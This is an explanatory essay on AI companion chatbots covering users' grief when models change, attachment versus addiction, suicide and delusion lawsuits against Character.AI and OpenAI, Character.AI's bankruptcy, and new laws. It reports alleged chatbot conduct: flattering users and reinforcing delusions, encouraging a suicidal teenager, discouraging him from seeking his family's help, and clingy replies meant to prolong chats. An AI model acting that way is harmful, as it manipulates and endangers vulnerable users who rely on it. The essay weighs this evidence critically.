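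But some people did grieve. On the AI-partner forum, about 17% of posts dealt with coping with updates and loss. One member said that losing access felt as if her heart had been ripped from her chest, and that the day her companion returned was among the best of her life. Another applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. Some users prepared for a change by saving conversations and writing descriptions of their companion's manner, so they could recreate it on another model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues stopped collecting posts that same month, so their study can't show how long anyone's grief lasted.

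The GPT-4o case also shows that a companion can seem to vanish even when its name and app stay the same. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that people experience an update as a loss when it changes enough of the features they recognise the companion by. One person might feel that loss after a change of voice alone, while another might accept the new voice as long as the companion remembered her dog's name.

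### Thirty changes at once

Two cases might be unusual, so Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted people's relationships with an AI. In 11, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. The rest included new limits on how long people could chat and what they could say.

For 19 of these changes, the researchers could analyse posts from the relevant Reddit forums, about seven million in all, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Software labelled each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and measured the emotional tone of words associated with grief. Their statistical model was, in outline:

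level on a given day = usual level + earlier trend + movements in other forums + jump at the change + change in trend afterwards

The other forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If bad news upset everybody on Reddit that week, posts there should show it too, and the model wouldn't blame the companion's company. This makes the study better than a simple before-and-after comparison. The average jumps were:

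| Sign in posts | Increase in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10% | 0.3% to 21% |
| Stress | 6% | 0.2% to 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | −1% to 25% |

There was no clear average increase in loneliness or depression. The increases that did appear are also smaller than they may sound. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before a change (an invented figure), an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 22. Two more people per 1,000 in danger would be serious, but the software can't show whether anyone is in danger. It detects words and short phrases that are common in forums for people in distress, so it may also flag "they killed her" when written about a chatbot.

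The researchers counted a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a record of people complaining about it. This leaves out updates that nobody minded, which probably makes the average look worse.

The differences between events are more informative. Loneliness rose more when the company took away something the relationship depended on, and also when it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. The second difference was 49%, but with so few events it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%. Stress and anxiety tended to ease after the first days, at least after the more disruptive changes. The study stops at two weeks, and someone who has lost a human partner would hardly have begun to recover by then.

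### Is it attachment?

An attached person seeks closeness and comfort from someone in particular, is distressed when separated from them, and feels secure enough because of them to go out and deal with the world. A child who runs to her mother after a fall and then goes back to the swings has shown all of these signs except distress at separation.

Some users' accounts fit all four. The woman with the nightmare turned to her AI partner for comfort, the member who sought a 13-hour shift was trying to get a companion back, and the member with borderline personality disorder went from her companion to her friends. Many people were distressed when GPT-4o disappeared, even though GPT-5 could also talk to them at any hour. "They are nothing like themselves on GPT-5," one wrote. This is some evidence that these users missed a particular companion rather than just any chatbot.

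Other evidence fits attachment less well. Nine of the 17 people whom Ma and colleagues interviewed had several AI partners for different needs. One man moved his partner to a new platform but kept the old chats because "that body is still part of her". Having several partners doesn't rule out attachment, since children can be attached to both parents and a grandmother. But a child can't rebuild her grandmother from saved messages. She also doesn't train her grandmother, whereas one forum member advised people to train their companions by telling them which remarks sounded too sterile. Some users' feelings may be closer to an author's love for a character than to a child's need for a parent.

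Questionnaires don't settle whether users are attached to their companions. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that its developers tested on 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. It doesn't measure distress at separation, so someone who would quickly get over losing the AI could still score high. A better test would be to replace each person's companion with one that was equally warm and capable but lacked the familiar manner and memories, and later bring back the original. If only the original comforted people, that would be hard to explain without something very like attachment. However, the test would be rather cruel, and an ethics committee might well refuse to approve it.

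### Is it addiction?

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* treats the same distress as a possible sign of addiction, comparing the anger and grief of Replika's users to withdrawal symptoms. It also suggests that erotic role-play made compulsive use more likely. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

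Distress at losing a companion doesn't show whether someone was attached or addicted, since either could cause it. People miss those they had good relationships with, and a widow who can't sleep and thinks constantly about her husband might score high on a questionnaire about withdrawal, though nobody would say she was addicted to him. Researchers would need to look for signs of addiction before the loss, such as users repeatedly failing to cut down, needing longer and longer conversations to get the same comfort, or carrying on even as they lost their jobs because of it. A few forum posts describe something like this, but the studies of service changes didn't measure it.

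*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* reviews research on problematic AI use and notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. They found repeated reports of distress, depressive symptoms and grief, but say the evidence doesn't establish dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. Half of the studies were purely qualitative, and none was a randomised trial. Because the review included only studies of disrupted companions, it can't show what share of users a disruption would upset.

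Some people bond with a particular AI so strongly that losing it hurts badly, but the evidence so far doesn't support going as far as either theory. At least as people describe them, these bonds meet several of the tests for attachment. There is little evidence that they are a distinct kind of addiction.

### Harm from the bond, or from ending it

If the widower grieved for his chatbot, his grief would show that he had come to care about his evenings with it, and that somebody had taken them away. It wouldn't show that the evenings had harmed him, just as his grief for his wife is no evidence that his marriage was bad for him. It also wouldn't show that they had done him good, since a smoker who quits is miserable for a while too.

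De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But he sees a risk that users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next, and any judgment of whether the bond was worth having should include that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot makes the widower 2 points less lonely for 300 days, then closes and leaves him 10 points lonelier for 30 days. He gains 600 point-days and loses 300. But if the lasting benefit is only half a point, which is closer to what the trials suggest, he gains 150, still loses 300, and would have been better off never starting.

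Losing a chatbot isn't painful for everyone. The ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues paid to take a break became slightly less lonely, but they mostly used it for work, had volunteered for the break and knew the break was temporary. In the British trial, relationship-seeking chatbots left people sadder when the conversations stopped. The effect probably depends a good deal on the kind of bond people had with the chatbot and who decided to end it.

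To separate the harm caused by the bond from the harm caused by losing it, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they took up a companion, while they had it, and for some months after it went. If their loneliness returned to its original level, most of the damage would have come from the loss. If they had been getting lonelier before the companion disappeared, and ended up lonelier than similar people who had never had one, the bond itself would be a more likely cause. No study of a service change has had measurements from before the bond began, because nobody knew in advance whose companion would disappear.

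Anyone who wants to protect users by removing companions also has to consider the distress that removal causes. Of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues compiled, 15 were made at least partly for safety, legal or similar reasons. The distress doesn't justify leaving a dangerous feature in place, but it is a reason to end things less abruptly. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were warned that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those who weren't, particularly if they were strongly attached. Letting people keep their conversations would also cost little. Eleven of Ma and colleagues' 17 participants stressed the importance of preserving the memory of the relationship, but only four of the 14 platforms they had used offered a full export of the chats. If the widower's app closed tomorrow, he might lose everything he had told it about his wife.

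## Deaths, lawsuits and the laws on companion chatbots

None of the trials or surveys was large enough to detect an effect on suicide. Most of what the public knows about the gravest harms comes from American lawsuits, whose filings quote private conversations that researchers rarely see. But a complaint gives only one side's account. Early in a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify letting the case continue.

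### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida schoolboy, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. A 2025 order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* summarises her allegations. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to her. He withdrew to his bedroom, gave up basketball and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without her. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

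Sewell's parents took his phone away five days before he died. He found it and told the character that he could come home to her right away, and the character urged him to. He died soon afterwards. The program may just have been continuing a love story in which "home" had its ordinary meaning. But in an earlier conversation he had told the same character that he would "keep living" and try to get back to her, and a person who remembered that might well have been alarmed.

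Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not cover the app because it was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, a family could sue over a missing age check but not over the plot of a romance. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism.

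In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Associated Press (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement is poor evidence about what caused Sewell's death, because companies also settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

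### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose assistant. Adam began using it regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry homework. By the end of the year he was telling it about his anxiety, the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and his thoughts of suicide. By March he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

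When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The Raines allege that ChatGPT later gave him information about methods. They also allege that when he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so someone would stop him, it asked him not to. If they are right, the chatbot discouraged him from getting help from his family.

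The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, particularly its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. They say OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. Their most useful evidence is that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. People who confide in a chatbot every night have long conversations, so single-question tests are a poor measure of their safety.

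OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, it blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use", among other things. The company also said that he had earlier mental health problems and ignored repeated suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", TechSpot reports.

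Adam's earlier problems make it harder to say what caused his death, but they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. A bad reply is probably most dangerous to someone who is already suicidal. It is also unsurprising that such a person would confide in ChatGPT, since OpenAI estimates, according to JURIST, that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with the chatbot each week.

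No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs.

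### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite the evidence against it. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and doctors have since described cases consistent with his warning. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had told her, "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later.

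Her chat logs show the chatbot encouraging the belief, which is better evidence than a relative's memory. But she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped taking the antipsychotic and started using both the stimulants and the chatbot again. The chatbot could have started the delusion, strengthened one that was already forming, or merely supplied its subject. Psychotic patients also had delusions about radio and television, but a chatbot, unlike a radio, can agree with a patient's delusion.

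Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Some other patients used chatbots to cope with loneliness or to understand their symptoms. The true number of harmed patients could be much higher, since doctors may not ask about chatbots or record the answers.

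Several lawsuits make similar allegations. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a suit by the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT worsened his delusions.

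In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This isn't evidence that ChatGPT made them ill, since roughly one adult in 250 has schizophrenia, a rate several times higher. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will still affirm the beliefs of many people who may be losing touch with reality.

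### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company told people, particularly parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite its sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

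These suits could succeed without settling much about companionship. A state that accuses a company of misleading its customers generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The complaints also cover bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so a judgment against OpenAI might have little to do with emotional attachment.

### What a case can and can't show

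If Adam's transcripts are as his parents describe, a widely used chatbot responded dangerously to a suicidal teenager over several months, despite the company's safeguards. One such case is enough to show that harm can happen this way, and a company that learns of it has good reason to fix the fault without waiting for statistics.

But no number of lawsuits can show how often this happens. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, it would mean about 72,000 deaths a year, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone:

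800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks, some of them about suicide. A few dozen lawsuits therefore don't show whether ChatGPT causes many deaths, hardly any, or fewer than it prevents.

A case also can't show for certain what would have happened otherwise. Without ChatGPT, Adam might have talked to his brother, to strangers on a forum that encouraged him, or to nobody. Courts ask whether a product was a substantial factor in a death. A jury can reach a reasonable view of that from the chats and the family's evidence, but its verdict would apply only to Adam's death.

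### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Suicides that chatbots help prevent don't lead to lawsuits, so evidence of benefit has to come from other sources. In the best-known study, published in *npj Mental Health Research* in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

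These students were judging what would have happened without Replika, which is as hard as judging what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT. Many people who think seriously about suicide never attempt it, so some of the thirty would probably have survived anyway. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and students who found Replika useless had mostly stopped using it. Still, it would be inconsistent to believe grieving parents about a chatbot's influence but dismiss survivors' accounts of their own thoughts.

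Both kinds of account can be true of the same product. Airbags saved thousands of lives in the 1990s but also killed some small children, so manufacturers redesigned them to inflate with less force. They didn't have to decide first whether airbags were good on balance. A similar approach to chatbots would keep whatever helped the thirty students while fixing the replies the Raines describe.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the chat records of people who died by suicide with those of similar people who talked about suicide and survived. If chatbots gave particular replies much more often to those who died, companies would know what to change first. The comparison would require families' consent and the companies' cooperation. Researchers would also have to account for differences in what users said, since people in greater danger say more alarming things, which may draw different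 replies.

### Character.AI's limits on minors and its bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher) founded Character Technologies, the company that makes Character.AI, in 2021. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, the chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine later thought was sentient. The app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until the summer of 2024. That August, Google rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology.

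After the first lawsuits, the company added parental controls and other protections for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats from late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Researchers could have used this sudden change to study whether companions harm teenagers, for example by comparing the sleep and moods of teenagers who lost access with those of 18-year-olds who kept it. But some teenagers surely lied about their age or moved to another app, and others may have been distressed at losing a character they were attached to.

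The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of over $50 million and says that the company blamed high development costs. Its filings, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), also mention "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". This evidence doesn't support blaming the bankruptcy on the lawsuits or the loss of teenage users alone.

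Character.AI's bankruptcy put its users' conversations up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, they said the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs, a new company, and a judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale until the court knew whether Character.AI had built its models from data it had no right to use. Jones also describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me".

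Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The whole bid, which also covers the brand, the app and the models, comes to about $1.50 per account. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.ai says that users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18s' accounts or data will go to the buyer. A court still has to approve both sales at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

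### What China and California are trying to prevent

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, mainly address the risk that companions are so attractive that users become dependent and neglect other people. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and deals mainly with companions that deceive people, mishandle a crisis or expose children to sexual material. An adult who spent every evening with a chatbot, knew it was an AI and was never suicidal would be a concern under China's rules but hardly at all under California's.

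| Subject | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing human contact | Companies may not make it a goal of the service | No rule |
| Reminders during long use | After two hours | Every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Romantic companions for minors | Banned, as are virtual relatives | Allowed, with limits on sexual content |

California also requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. A company must publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must report how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

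Other states have also passed laws. New York's requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users of all ages, at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. Washington's, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, comes closer to China's focus on dependence. It bars companies from using manipulative techniques to prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as having the chatbot act lonely when the minor tries to leave.

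### Speech, privacy and vague wording

American courts may strike down some of these rules. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a free-market think tank, criticises Judge Conway for leaving open whether a chatbot's words are speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free-speech group, says she gave the question only a cursory look. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only a correlation with aggression. A ban on romantic chatbots for teenagers could fail for the same reason, since no trial has yet tested companions with children. A requirement to say "this is AI" is safer, because courts more readily accept laws that make companies state plain facts.

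Lawsuits may also restrict useful products. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it hadn't been careless. He argues that courts see the injuries and miss the less visible benefits. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That seems unlikely, given how much OpenAI has grown since the Raines sued. But a small company might well stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which could leave someone like the thirty Replika users with nobody to tell. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to banning chatbots for minors.

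Protecting minors also means finding out which users are minors. A company can ask for identity documents, scan faces or guess ages from conversations, but all three give it more private information about adults too. A draft of China's rules required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. Character.AI's auction shows that such records can end up with a buyer the users never heard of. California avoids some of this data collection by applying its rules for minors only when the company knows that a user is a minor, but this gives companies a reason not to find out.

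The laws' wording is also a problem. China's rule may be hard to enforce against a company that replaces people's friends, since few companies would write down that this is their goal. California's definition is so broad that it may cover assistants whose makers never thought of them as companions.

### Which rules the research supports

Washington's rule on goodbyes has the best evidence behind it. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, clingy or teasing replies kept people chatting after they had tried to leave, mostly because they were curious or annoyed. Users would lose very little from a ban on such replies. The participants were adults, so there is no obvious reason to protect only minors.

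There is also a good case for limiting chatbots' claims of loneliness or love, at least by default. In the month-long British trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder when the conversations ended and did not measurably improve their health. Adults could still choose a more affectionate companion.

Labels are useful against deception but probably do little about attachment. Most users of companions already know they are talking to an AI, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people were just as easily swayed by flattery when they knew it came from an AI. Some researchers worry that repeatedly reminding isolated users that nobody is there could hurt them. A company could test this by randomly varying how often the reminder appears.

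The evidence for time limits is weaker. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but nobody has shown that a reminder after two or three hours gets anyone to stop chatting. Neither China's reminder nor New York's repeated one would interrupt the widower, who chats for an hour or two. Adam, who chatted for 3.7 hours a day, might not have seen many reminders either if he spread that time over several sessions.

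Crisis referrals are a sensible minimum. But if OpenAI is right that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help, it did much of what California's referral rule requires, and he still died. The number of referrals is therefore a poor measure of whether users are safer. GPT-4o's falling scores suggest that testing how chatbots respond over hundreds of messages would be more informative. It would also help to check whether people who receive a referral contact anyone.

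The rules for minors are based mostly on a few terrible cases and the reasonable belief that teenagers are easier to influence than adults. That is enough to justify keeping sexual role-play away from a 14-year-old, but it is weaker support for China's ban on all virtual partners and relatives for minors, which would also cover a shy 17-year-old practising how to ask somebody out.

California's law has no rule about flattery, although the experiments on flattery are among the strongest in the field. A chatbot could meet the law's requirements to label itself as AI, refer users to a helpline and remind teenagers to take breaks, and still tell every user who describes a family quarrel that the other person was at fault.
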